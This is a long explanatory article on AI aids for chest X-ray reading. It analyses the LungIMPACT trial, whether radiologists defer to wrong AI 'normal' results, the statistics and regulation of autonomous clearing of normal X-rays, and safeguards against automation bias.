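LungIMPACT compared days with AI prioritisation to days without it, not AI to no AI. Readers in both groups saw the same kind of AI output, so the trial can't measure how that output affected the number of cancers they found. Suppose the marks helped readers find 40 cancers they would have missed alone, and the absence of a mark led them to overlook 10 they would have found. About half of each number would fall in each group, and the two groups would still look the same.

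Woznitza and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that the result for CT makes it more likely that a comparison with no AI would show no meaningful difference. That doesn't follow, because prioritisation changes when somebody writes the report, while a mark on the image can change what the report says. A patient whose report changes from normal to suspicious could gain months, as the trial's figures on cancer patients suggest. The Korean trial at a health-screening centre did randomise the marks, and radiologists found more nodules with them, but its participants were mostly healthy people at a check-up.

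The team plans to compare AI with no AI in a later economic analysis. It knows of only one other randomised trial, in Glasgow, which is also about prioritisation.

### What did the software and the readers disagree about?

The software and the human report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3%. A disagreement about any finding counted, so an X-ray was discordant even if both described the same tumour and only the software mentioned an enlarged heart. This is why the discordant X-rays included 387 cancers, although only 75 cancer patients had an X-ray that was normal according to one reading and abnormal according to the other.

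Experienced chest radiologists and reporting radiographers reviewed 26,505 of the 28,261 disagreements. The other 1,756 were not reviewed because the team had capped the number of reviews for common findings that were unlikely to be serious. Adding up the reviewers' recommendations gives 4,994 X-rays with something actionable, or 18.8% of those reviewed. The paper's abstract wrongly gives 6,750 (23.9%). That figure comes from subtracting the 21,511 X-rays that needed no action from all 28,261 disagreements, which counts the unreviewed X-rays as actionable.

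| Reviewer's conclusion | X-rays | Lung cancers diagnosed after the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to act on | 21,511 | 57 |
| Suspected lung cancer | 672 | 232 |
| Nodule that needs a CT scan | 559 | 52 |
| Suspected cancer elsewhere | 52 | 5 |
| Other chest finding for a lung specialist | 488 | 11 |
| Finding outside the chest for another hospital specialist | 146 | 0 |
| Incidental finding for the GP | 3,077 | 21 |

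Most of the actionable findings were minor matters for a GP. The 1,231 X-rays with a suspected lung cancer or a nodule that needed a CT scan are more serious. In many of these, the original reader had probably already reported the tumour or nodule and disagreed with the software about something else, so the figure isn't a count of missed findings.

Readers have to reject many of the software's nodule marks. On the discordant X-rays, the software marked 5,783 nodules that the trial classed as false positives and 1,306 that it classed as real, and missed 343 real ones. Readers told the team that they could dismiss most false marks quickly. But 150 of the 5,783 false marks (2.6%) were on X-rays of people who were later diagnosed with lung cancer, about four times the rate in the whole trial. In some of these cases, everybody probably saw the cancer, and the reviewer classed the tumour as an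 opacity instead of a nodule. In others, the mark may have been a real warning that both the reader and the reviewer rejected.

The paper reports that the software had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 78% for nodules. Both figures cover only the discordant X-rays, excluding the 65,065 on which the software and the report agreed about everything. Most of those presumably showed no nodule, so the specificity across all the X-rays must have been well above 90%.

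### The 558 cancers

During the trial and its follow-up, 558 patients were diagnosed with lung cancer. The team recorded whether each patient's X-ray was normal or abnormal according to the software and according to the report.

| Software | Report | Patients | Median days to CT | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 8 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 46 | 106 |
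| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 15 | 50 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 72 | 177 |

How long patients waited for a diagnosis depended mostly on whether the report was abnormal. After an abnormal report, they typically had a diagnosis in 38 days if the software had also flagged the X-ray and 50 if it hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. After a normal report, they waited months, even if the software had flagged the X-ray in the image archive.

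Correct warnings that readers dismissed are most likely to be found among the 53 patients whose X-rays the software flagged but the reader called normal. Arjun Nair, a radiologist on the team, told UCLH that these cases interested him most, partly because they could show how to train readers better. So far the team knows of only a few in which the reader definitely made a mistake.

The labels are too broad to settle the question. "Abnormal" meant that the software had marked any of 29 findings, many of them unrelated to cancer. It may have marked the tumour in some of the 53 cases, but in others it may have missed the tumour and marked an enlarged heart. The reader would then have been right to dismiss the mark, and may even have been reassured by the unmarked lungs. The 450 patients in the first row cannot all be counted as people whose cancer both the software and the reader recognised,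 because a report that mentioned only fluid around the lung was also labelled abnormal.

The table also doesn't show how much of the waiting was avoidable. Tumours that both sides missed were probably smaller or better hidden than the rest, and the patients may have been less ill. Hospitals don't normally have an expert check every disagreement, so the trial may also have shortened some waits in the second row, if a reviewer noticed a suspicious shadow and the hospital called the patient back.

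The number of missed cancers is probably too low as well. Patients X-rayed on the last day of the trial were followed for only 156 days, but cancers on X-rays that both sides had called normal took a median of 177 days to diagnose. Some of these patients must have been diagnosed after the team stopped counting.

Readers with AI called 86 of the 558 cancers normal, or 15%. In Leeds, where readers had no AI, the first X-ray report described no abnormality in 7% of patients. The two studies measured misses differently, so these figures do not show that AI doubled them. The Leeds team looked back one year from diagnosis, whereas LungIMPACT followed its first patients forward for almost two. The Leeds team also counted a report as abnormal if it mentioned anything unusual, while LungIMPACT seems to have counted only the findings on its list.

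### Did readers defer to a wrong "normal"?

Readers missed 33 (60%) of the 55 cancers that the software called normal and 53 (10.5%) of the 503 that it called abnormal. They were thus almost six times as likely to miss a cancer if the software had missed it too. In the laboratory experiments, a wrong "normal" made readers miss cancers they could otherwise recognise. The same may have happened here, but these figures alone don't establish it.

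But the pattern would appear even if every reader had ignored the software, because some tumours are hard for anyone to see. Suppose 80 of the 558 cancers were faint and 478 were plain, and the software missed 60% of the faint ones and 1.5% of the plain ones. Suppose readers who never looked at its output missed 65% and 7%, respectively.

| | Software calls it normal | Software calls it abnormal |
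|---|---|---|
| Faint cancers | 48 | 32 |
| Faint cancers that readers call normal | 31.2 | 20.8 |
| Plain cancers | 7 | 471 |
| Plain cancers that readers call normal | 0.5 | 33.0 |
| All that readers call normal, invented example | 31.7 of 55 | 53.8 of 503 |
| All that readers call normal, LungIMPACT | 33 of 55 | 53 of 503 |

The invented numbers almost exactly match the trial's, even though they include no deference to the software. In this example, most of the cancers the software misses are faint, and readers miss most faint cancers anyway.

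Many other combinations of faint tumours and deference would fit the trial's figures equally well, so the figures do not establish whether radiologists deferred to the AI.

Some independent evidence suggests that radiologists and software struggle with the same images. The Cleveland study of overlooked cancers tested another Qure.ai product, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *AI-Driven Chest X-Ray Analysis Promises Enhanced Cancer Detection* (2026). The original readers presumably had no AI to defer to, and the software flagged only about a quarter of the cancers they had missed. The Qure.ai product used in LungIMPACT called 90% of all the cancers abnormal. The Cleveland sample was tiny and the two products count different findings, but a gap that wide suggests that software struggles with many of the tumours people miss.

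An expert review of the 33 cancers whose X-rays the software and the radiologist both classified as normal could show how many were visible. The trial's safety review was not designed to do this. It covered disagreements between the software and the report, so it would miss cases where the radiologist deferred completely to the software.

The laboratory results allow a rough estimate of how many missed cancers could be due to deference. The software called 55 cancers normal, and readers found 22 of them. If readers had lost 31% of the cancers they would have found alone, as at Brown, they would have found about 32 without the software, and deference would account for 10 of the 33 misses. With the 45% loss from the Nottingham mammography study, it would account for 18. These 10 to 18 misses represent between one in 9,000 and one in 5,000 of the trial's X-rays. If the software did not influence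 readers, the number is zero. None of these estimates includes cancers that the software left unmarked while marking something else, or cancers that readers found only because of a mark.

### The study of 41 hospitals

The central European study that found 209 new cancers is five times the size of LungIMPACT but addresses a narrower question. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports on the study's presentation at a European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) congress on AI and digital oncology. The software analysed X-rays taken for any reason, including injuries. Radiologists reviewed the images, and an external panel re-examined those the software had flagged.

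The external panel gave flagged X-rays an extra human reading that they would not normally have had, and a second reader can find overlooked tumours without any software. Because the study had no control group, its results can't show how much the software contributed and how much the panel did.

The 209 cancers amount to 0.42 per 1,000 X-rays, compared with 6.0 per 1,000 in LungIMPACT. The patients were very different, since GPs had referred everyone in the English trial, often because of symptoms. LungIMPACT also checked every patient for a later diagnosis, whereas the 209 are only the new cancers found among the 4,288 X-rays selected for follow-up. The count excludes any cancers among the other 490,400 X-rays, which is where any patient harmed by a wrong "normal" would be.

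Daniel Kvak, who presented the results, said the project was finding patients earlier. Of those with a first lung cancer diagnosis, 44.1% were at stages 1 to 3, compared with 29.3% of those whose cancer was already known or treated. This comparison is weak evidence for his claim, because the second group is likely to include people whose disease has returned or spread since their first diagnosis. It would probably look more advanced whatever software the hospital used. Both figures also include stage 3, which is not early lung cancer.

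Kvak is chief technology officer of Carebot, a Czech company that sells AI for chest X-rays. Hundreds of medical facilities use its products, according to Euro.cz's *Český startup našel rakovinu, kterou by lékaři přehlédli*. One investor said that radiologists' stories of findings they might have overlooked helped persuade it to invest. The company therefore has an interest in how people interpret the 209 cancers. In LungIMPACT, an independent statistician did the analysis without input from the developer or the investigators.

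### Why is there no named patient?

No court, coroner, safety body or incident database appears to have published a case in which a reader missed a named patient's lung cancer after an AI aid had classified the chest X-ray as normal. Such misses have almost certainly occurred. The 33 people in the last row of the LungIMPACT table had lung cancer despite a normal software result and a normal report, although some of their tumours may have been impossible to see.

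Two other anonymous cases come from a Hong Kong study of CT screening in people who had never smoked but had a close relative with lung cancer. The software read all 1,788 scans first and passed only the 42% with a nodule of at least 5 mm to radiologists. Tribuna do Paraná's *IA detecta câncer em quem nunca fumou e resultado surpreende médicos* reports that the programme found 34 cancers, and that two people with a negative AI result were also diagnosed later. Radiologists never saw those two people's scans, so they could not have deferred to the software.

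Harmful deference is hard to recognise, even for the radiologist responsible, who may never hear of the later diagnosis. Someone has to go back to the old X-ray, decide that the tumour was visible, and find out what the software had shown. The marked image may still be in the archive, but a reviewer can't tell from it whether the radiologist looked at the marks or what the radiologist would have written without them. In Tracey's case, which did not involve AI, investigators couldn't establish whether a radiologist had opened her earlier X-ray. The Hawke's Bay radiologist could not remember whether he had seen the nodule he failed to report.

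A lawsuit may not reveal the software's role either. The family's lawyers need to show that a competent radiologist would have reported the tumour, and they can do so without mentioning AI. Staff at the LungIMPACT hospitals told Stavropoulou and colleagues that the law was unclear about whether the doctor who relied on AI or the institution that bought it would be liable if it contributed to a wrong diagnosis.

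Many cases also settle privately. Wendi Lui, a pastry chef from Portland, Oregon, died of lung cancer after a radiologist failed to report a mass on two of her annual breast-screening scans. Nothing in the coverage suggests that AI was involved. Hindustan Times' *Grieving Portland family awarded $7.8 million after doctor missed a cancerous mass* reports that the defendants offered her husband Gene several settlements on condition that he never discuss the case. He refused because he wanted people to know what had happened. Without his refusal and the medical training that helped him notice the problem, the case would probably have stayed unknown.

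Head Topics' *Jury Awards $7.8 Million to Family of Oregon Woman* dates the first scan to 2018, the diagnosis to 2020 and the lawsuit to 2024. The jury reached its verdict in 2026, about eight years after the scan. The LungIMPACT trial began in July 2023, and none of its five radiology departments had used an AI tool before. At the same pace, a lawsuit over an X-ray from the trial's first month would begin in 2029 and reach a verdict in 2031.

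## Can AI clear normal chest X-rays without a radiologist?

In LungIMPACT, a human read every X-ray, including those on which the software found nothing. Supporters of autonomous reporting want the software to issue a normal report by itself whenever it is very confident that an X-ray shows nothing important, leaving radiologists to read the rest.

Letting AI clear normal chest X-rays is attractive in a country with too few radiologists. Software doesn't get tired, works at night and usually needs only minutes per image. Patients with normal X-rays would get their results sooner, and so would everyone else, because radiologists would have a shorter queue.

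Avoiding harmful deference is, by itself, a poor reason to remove the reader. A reader who always accepted a wrong "normal" would miss the same cancers as software working alone, and real readers do better. In LungIMPACT, readers found 22 of the 55 cancers on X-rays that the software marked normal. Without a reader, the same software at the same settings would have missed those 22 as well, about one for every 4,200 X-rays in the trial.

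A better argument for letting AI clear normal X-rays is that it would save radiologists time. Radiologists in the Korean hospital spent 11 seconds on images that the AI had classified as normal. If they catch little in that time, they might do more good by spending it on doubtful images. The manufacturer would also have to show that its product is safe without a human to correct it, whereas the maker of an ordinary AI aid can leave the final responsibility to the radiologist.

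### Where the law allows it

At least one AI product is already allowed to report chest X-rays in Europe without a radiologist. Oxipit, a company founded in Lithuania, launched ChestLink in 2022 as the first product with a class IIb CE certificate for autonomous chest X-ray analysis, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. The certificate allows its sale throughout the European Economic Area. Sectra, a Swedish imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 (Sectra, 2026). Software from the company Vara has also been allowed to report normal mammograms alone in 32 European countries since September 2026, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026).

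In Great Britain, the requirement for a human to sign off every report comes from the law on medical radiation. The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* allows software to support the reader but rules out autonomous use. The guidance is not binding, and a court would make the final decision, but a hospital would take a large risk by ignoring it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (January 2026) called autonomous AI "not currently permissible or well-evidenced", but noted that large British trials are exploring it.

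British rules on AI products are about to change. A national commission published 44 recommendations in September 2026, and Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that all of them have been accepted. They include authorising products in stages and collecting more evidence on them once hospitals are using them. Making products easier to authorise would not by itself change the radiation rules.

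Two other legal problems would remain. The first is that data-protection law lets people opt out of significant decisions made entirely by a machine, so hospitals would need a separate route for patients who wanted a human reader. Many might, because only 5% of respondents in a survey cited by Nash and colleagues endorsed autonomous AI, although 80% supported AI in radiology. The second is who would be liable for a missed cancer. Under one approach mentioned by the Royal College, the manufacturer is solely liable when its product works autonomously.

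American regulators have been more cautious than European ones with chest X-rays. In June 2026, the Food and Drug Administration gave its breakthrough designation, which speeds up review, to Aidoc software that drafts preliminary reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, would go further and have radiologists see only the breast images that AI flags as abnormal. In Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI*, the radiologist Mohammed Suhail replies that AI-only reading would immediately cause harm and deaths. The amount of harm depends mostly on the threshold at which the AI flags an image as abnormal.

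### Three thresholds in Denmark

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024) looked for a suitable threshold in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*. They used chest X-rays of 1,961 adults from four Danish hospitals in January 2020. Two chest radiologists, who did not see the AI output, classified 1,231 of the images as "remarkable" and 730 as "unremarkable", which could include certain minor findings agreed in advance. The team then adapted a commercial product to give each image a single probability of being remarkable.

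The table shows what the AI would have cleared at three settings. The last two columns are calculated from the published sensitivities.

| Sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Remarkable X-rays wrongly cleared | Share of all X-rays cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 of 730 (24.5%) | about 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 344 of 730 (47.1%) | about 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 385 of 730 (52.7%) | about 25 | 21% |

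Lowering the threshold from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 165 more unremarkable X-rays but adds about 11 errors. Lowering it further to 98.0% clears only 41 more and adds about 12 more errors, which seems like a poor trade-off.

Louis Plesner said that AI could have reported more than 20% of all the X-rays while making fewer clinically relevant errors than the hospitals did. That share corresponds to the least cautious of the three settings, 98.0% sensitivity. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) shows an X-ray that the AI would have wrongly cleared at this setting but not at the two stricter ones. The patient was a 67-year-old woman with a tumour that looked like a pleural plaque, a usually harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The original radiologist had reported it and sent her for a CT scan.

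The study also compared how serious the mistakes were. The team set the AI to the same sensitivity as the hospitals' own reports, 87.2%, so that each missed about 158 remarkable X-rays. A chest radiologist then graded the misses without knowing which came from the AI and which from the reports. A miss was critical if the radiologist would have phoned the referring doctor about the finding, checked the patient's file for whether someone had acted on it, or asked for follow-up imaging. The AI had 27 critical misses, compared with 14 in the reports (p = 0.01).

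Plesner's explanation is that radiologists consider the patient's situation when they interpret an image, and the software does not know that situation. An AI therefore has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to be equally safe. In this study, the AI had no more critical misses than the radiologists' reports once its sensitivity reached 95.4%. This result is reassuring but is only weak evidence about lung cancer in particular, because the critical findings included broken ribs and misplaced catheters.

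The AI would save less time than you might expect from the share of images it clears. At the 99.0% setting, it would clear about 1,800 of every 10,000 X-rays. If a radiologist examines each for 25 seconds, the middle of HSSIB's range, that saves about 13 hours, plus the time to write the reports. A department with many GP patients should save more, because fewer of them have an abnormal X-ray than these hospital patients, whose median age was 72. Oxipit estimates that ChestLink can automate 15% to 40% of daily chest X-ray reporting, and first runs the software on a hospital's old images to find the figure for that hospital.

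### Larger studies

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of this idea in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. Only two were prospective, with the AI processing new X-rays as they arrived. One came from a hospital in Singapore, and the other, which was much larger, came from Vasilev's own group in Russia. The table shows these two and three of the retrospective studies. The reviewers reconstructed most of the counts from published percentages.

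| Study | X-rays | Share cleared | Abnormal X-rays among those cleared | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive check-ups, Russia (prospective) | 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 (1 in 1,088) | 99.9% |
| Hospital patients, Singapore (prospective) | 20,944 | 28.6% | 299 (1 in 20) | 97.6% |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 (1 in 1,250) | 96.2% |
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 (1 in 1,000) | 66.7% |
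| Mixed patients, East Kent | 993 | 39.3% | 3 (1 in 130) | 99.4% |

The 100% specificity in the Russian result is not reliable, because the reconstructed counts assume that all 260,058 X-rays the AI did not clear were abnormal. That would mean 45% of people at a preventive check-up had an abnormal chest, while the review puts the usual share between 1% and 20%. With the same 290 errors, sensitivity would be 99.5% and specificity 61% if the true share was 10%, or 95% and 55% if it was 1%. The AI may still have cleared more than half of the images with few errors.

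Similarly, the review says the AI in an earlier study by Plesner's group could have cleared 28% of X-rays, but by the review's own counts, that is the share of normal X-rays. The AI could have cleared 8.5% of all X-rays, which is the share that determines how much it would reduce the workload.

Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the technology is ready for clinical practice, but their evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. They rated five of the 11 studies at high risk of bias, and the studies counted abnormalities of all kinds, so a missed early cancer counts the same as any other missed abnormality.

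In the Indian study, the AI missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet only one in 1,000 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal. The AI in Singapore missed far fewer abnormalities, but one in 20 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal. This is because hardly any of the people in India had an abnormal X-ray, whereas most of the patients in Singapore did.

### Why 99.97% can mean very little

The same effect produces reassuring numbers for lung cancer in the Greater Manchester study by Bramley and colleagues. At the settings the team chose, the AI had a sensitivity of 95.87%, a specificity of 79.11% and a negative predictive value of 99.95%. The team only wanted to decide which X-rays a human should read first, but others could use the negative predictive value to argue for autonomous reporting.

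The team measured sensitivity on 1,282 cancers that a reader had already reported as abnormal, of which the software flagged 1,229. For the other two figures, it used the 13,802 X-rays of GPs' patients and assumed that 1% of them, or 138, showed a cancer. If the software missed the same share of these, it would miss about six. It would also leave 10,809 cancer-free X-rays unflagged, so 99.95% of the 10,815 unflagged X-rays would be free of cancer. The team also used the same X-rays to help choose the settings, and accepts that the software may do worse elsewhere.

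Suppose 10,000 people have a chest X-ray and 60 of them have lung cancer, the same proportion as in LungIMPACT. At the Manchester settings, the software flags 57.5 of the cancers and misses 2.5. Of the 9,940 people without cancer, it clears 7,864. The negative predictive value is 7,864 divided by 7,866, or 99.97%. The table compares this with three other ways of clearing the same 10,000 X-rays.

| | X-rays cleared | Cancers among them | Negative predictive value |
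|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester settings | 7,866 | 2.5 | 99.97% |
| A product that flags 43.0% of GPs' X-rays and 92.6% of cancers | 5,700 | 4.4 | 99.92% |
| Manchester specificity, but 50% sensitivity | 7,894 | 30 | 99.62% |
| Every X-ray called normal | 10,000 | 60 | 99.40% |

Software that misses half of all cancers still has a negative predictive value of 99.62%, and clearing every X-ray would give 99.40%. Excellent and useless software therefore differ by only about half a percentage point on this measure. The second row describes a real product, and *Prevalence of AI findings on Chest X-ray in patients with lung cancer* reports its results for 4,408 X-rays from patients with the disease. It would miss almost twice as many cancers as the Manchester settings while clearing fewer X-rays, yet its negative predictive value is only 0.05 percentage points lower.

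The figure of 2.5 missed cancers is more useful. It is too low as an estimate of how many people with a cleared X-ray have cancer, because the Manchester sample contains only cancers that a human had reported as abnormal. But it is roughly right as an estimate of how many patients would lose a correct report if nobody read the cleared images. In LungIMPACT, readers caught 22 cancers that the AI had missed, or 2.4 per 10,000 X-rays, which is very close given that the product and method were different. If English hospitals cleared X-rays requested by GPs at settings like these, about 500 patients a year would lose the report that should have sent them for further tests. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, but it would also save less time.

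A department considering such a product should therefore ask how many lung cancers it would clear per 10,000 of the department's own X-rays, and how many of those cancers the department's readers had reported. It should also ask for the product's sensitivity among all patients later diagnosed with lung cancer, with early cancers counted separately, and for the share of all X-rays the product clears at the same threshold.

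A department should also ask how many cancers each figure is based on. A product that missed none of 300 cancers could still have a true miss rate of 1%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. At 60 cancers per 10,000 X-rays, a department would need 50,000 X-rays to collect 300 cancers. Stage 1 and 2 cancers make up about 29% of the total in England, so collecting 300 of those would take about 170,000 X-rays.

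### Faint cancers

A product can have good average sensitivity but still perform poorly on the small tumours that a surgeon could remove. The product in the second row of the table labelled a nodule on only 32.7% of the cancer patients' X-rays. It flagged most of the others for different changes, such as an opacity, and a small early cancer may not cause any of these.

Defenders of autonomous reporting can fairly point out that radiologists miss many faint cancers too. In LungIMPACT, the readers and the software both called 33 cancers normal, so removing the readers would have made no difference to those. The harm from removing readers should therefore be measured only by the cancers they would have found. LungIMPACT had 22 patients whose cancers only the readers found.

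Symptoms also matter. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who reads the GP's note can recommend one, but software that analyses only the image can't. Hospitals could limit autonomous reports to people at low risk, such as visa applicants without symptoms. That would be much safer, but it would exclude most of the X-rays that English GPs' patients are waiting to have reported.

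### Drift

Software that was safe when a hospital bought it can become less accurate after an update, with a new X-ray machine or as the patients change. Radiologists who read every image have some chance of noticing. Once they stop reading the images it clears, the hospital also loses its usual audits, which compare one reader's report with another's.

Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the cleared images. But missed cancers are so rare that the sample would seldom include one. Suppose a department takes 10,000 X-rays a year for GPs, uses the AI at the Manchester settings and rereads 5% of the cleared images. The 393 images reread each year would include a missed cancer about once every eight years. If an update to the AI tripled the number of misses, the sample would include one about every three years, and the radiologist would still have to recognise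 it. A radiologist who knew that the AI had cleared an image might defer to it, so the sample should go into the ordinary worklist without a label.

Pooling the results across hospitals would work better. The Royal College wants a single national system for monitoring AI products, mainly so that doctors can report errors easily and hear quickly about problems elsewhere. If every English hospital reread 5% of its cleared GP X-rays, the combined sample would contain about 27 missed cancers a year, and a tripling of that number would be obvious within months, at least for a widely used product. The College also wants the regulator to review significant software updates, since its members complain of "unannounced or poorly explained" changes.

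A hospital can catch more obvious faults by itself. If the software usually flags 21% of the X-rays requested by GPs and the share falls to 15%, the hospital should be able to notice the change within a month or so. But an update that made the software slightly worse at detecting faint nodules would barely affect that share.

### A queue with more disease in it

Autonomous reporting would also change the mix of X-rays that radiologists read. In the example with 10,000 X-rays, one in 167 shows a cancer. After the software has cleared some, radiologists read the remaining 2,134, of which one in 37 shows a cancer. Nash and colleagues worry that a list without easy cases would be more tiring and lead to more errors. They also expect radiologists who rarely see a normal chest to become less sure of what one looks like, and trainees to have fewer chances to learn it.

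A higher rate of disease in the queue could also help if it made readers more willing to call an image abnormal, as it seems to have done in the Swedish mammography experiment. They might then catch more of the cancers the software had flagged, though more healthy people would have a CT scan. The effect would probably be smaller, because the queue would have one cancer in 37 rather than the one in two of that experiment.

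Nash and colleagues propose more frequent breaks, teaching lists of normal images, and returning a random selection of cleared X-rays to the queue. All of these use some of the time that autonomous reporting was supposed to save radiologists, and at the strictest Danish threshold it would have spared them only 9 of every 100 X-rays.

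## Which safeguards reduce harmful deference?

For now, radiologists will still read most chest X-rays, many of them with AI output on the screen. Hospitals therefore need ways to keep wrong output from leading radiologists to misread X-rays they would otherwise have read correctly.

A safeguard against harmful deference has to work on the images where the AI is wrong. Average accuracy can't show whether it does, because the AI is right about most images. A change that makes readers trust the AI more can raise average accuracy and still make harmful deference worse. The Brown experiment tested boxes on the image and a promise to delete the AI's result, but found only weak evidence that either helped.

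### Reading the image before seeing the AI

According to AuntMinnieEurope, Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan, which ran the 2026 mammography experiment with deliberately wrong AI output, suggests that radiologists read each image unaided and write down their impression before they see the output. The team's results give this little support, because radiologists followed the wrong output almost as often when they saw it after reading the image unaided as when they saw it first.

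*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders using real software that made its own mistakes. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI output at once, and eight had to record their own answers first. The table covers the findings on which the lead radiologist expected experts to agree most.

| | AI shown at once | Own answer first |
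|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Findings missed when the AI was wrong | 27% | 25% |
| False positives when the AI was wrong | 41% | 36% |

The radiologists who answered first did slightly better when the AI was wrong, but with so few participants the difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the difference came from false alarms. The two groups missed almost the same share of findings, and misses are the errors that matter most in lung cancer.

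Answering before they saw the AI output seems to have made these radiologists reluctant to change their answers. They revised only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing it, and changed their minds in about 5% of their disagreements with the AI. Sticking with a first answer protects against bad advice but also means ignoring good advice, and the AI was more accurate than they were. Compared with the other group, they rated the AI as less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

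In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants read X-rays and gave an answer before seeing any AI feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students. Answering first made harmful deference measurable but did not prevent it in this group.

The effect on reading time is unclear. Both groups of veterinary radiologists took about 190 seconds per image on average, but individuals ranged from one minute to more than six. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of lung nodules on CT. Compared with reading without AI, second reading took 77.5 seconds longer per case and concurrent reading took 11.4 seconds less. Neither difference was significant, and the 95% confidence interval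 for concurrent reading was about eight minutes faster to eight minutes slower, which is too imprecise for planning. In the CT studies where concurrent reading was faster than second reading, it was only minimally less accurate, according to the European guide *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*.

Second reading is unlikely to save time, because radiologists who do the first step properly complete a full unaided reading before they look at the AI output. *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025) makes the same point about any method that delays the AI's findings or has clinicians analyse the image independently. A department that bought the software to clear a backlog would therefore lose much of the benefit it paid for.

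Hurried radiologists may skip the step of reading an X-ray themselves before they see the AI output. In the Korean hospital that timed its radiologists, AI saved 1.5 seconds per chest X-ray, so an extra two seconds of unaided reading would cancel the gain. A hospital can lock the AI output until the radiologist enters an answer, but it can't make the radiologist think about that answer. In the experiment with dogs, every answer on the form was set to "no" by default, so a participant could have revealed the AI output with one click, without judging anything. A radiologist with 60 X-rays waiting would be tempted to do the same, and the temptation would be strongest on busy days, when an independent reading is most needed.

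### Lower thresholds

A hospital can also reduce the number of wrong "normal" results by lowering the threshold at which the software marks an image. The hypothetical product from the first section misses 20 of 100 cancers at its high threshold and 5 at its low one. If readers working alone would find half of those missed cancers, but overlook 31% of that half when they see no mark, as at Brown, then deference would make them miss about three cancers at the high threshold and fewer than one at the low threshold.

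Readers might defer more at the low threshold, because the absence of a mark is more reliable evidence there that a scan is clear. But even if they missed every unmarked cancer they would otherwise have found, they would lose only two or three cancers, slightly fewer than at the high threshold. The low threshold also requires readers to check 1,500 more false marks per 10,000 healthy people.

*Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues, 2026) tested how radiologists respond when the AI's detection threshold changes. Six radiologists read 375 chest X-rays in two sessions a month apart. In each session, they read the images first without AI and then with it. The AI was at a sensitive setting in one session and a more specific setting in the other, and the radiologists didn't know which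 was in use. The table gives the results for nodules, larger masses and patches of dense lung.

| | Sensitive setting | Specific setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the AI alone | 97.1% | 92.8% |
| Specificity of the AI alone | 39.0% | 54.7% |
| Radiologists' sensitivity, before → with AI | 88.7% → 92.0% | 87.9% → 91.1% |
| Radiologists' specificity, before → with AI | 54.8% → 52.3% | 59.1% → 57.3% |

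Tomiyama and colleagues conclude that the high-specificity setting gave radiologists better specificity than the high-sensitivity setting (57.3% against 52.3%), without a significant loss of sensitivity. However, most of that five-point gap existed before the radiologists saw any AI output. The AI lowered their specificity by 2.5 points at the high-sensitivity setting and 1.8 points at the high-specificity setting, and it raised their sensitivity by 3.2 points at both. The choice of threshold therefore had little effect on the radiologists' performance, although it greatly changed the software's own.

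The study doesn't show whether the lower threshold reduced harmful deference, because it doesn't report results separately for the images the AI got wrong. There were also too few of these images to tell. Of the 139 abnormal X-rays, the AI classified 4 as normal at the lower, more sensitive threshold and 10 at the higher, more specific one.

The Nottingham mammography team also wants thresholds that reduce the AI's misses without increasing the number of marks, since readers took 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds over cases with none, according to AuntMinnie. For the same model, a threshold that reduces misses also adds marks, so a hospital has to accept more marks or buy better software.

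### Explanations

Many products explain their output, in the hope that radiologists will notice when the explanation is bad. A local explanation marks the part of the image that most influenced the output, usually with a box or a coloured heatmap. A global explanation shows similar images from earlier patients, so the radiologist can see what kind of case the software is comparing this one to.

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment in which Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared the two. Each of 220 doctors, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was wrong in a quarter of the readings. The table shows the doctors' accuracy.

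| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the doctors did badly with both kinds of explanation, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. Accuracy over all the readings works out to about 75% with boxes and 70% with comparison images, so a hospital that looked only at the average would choose boxes and might mistake them for a safeguard.

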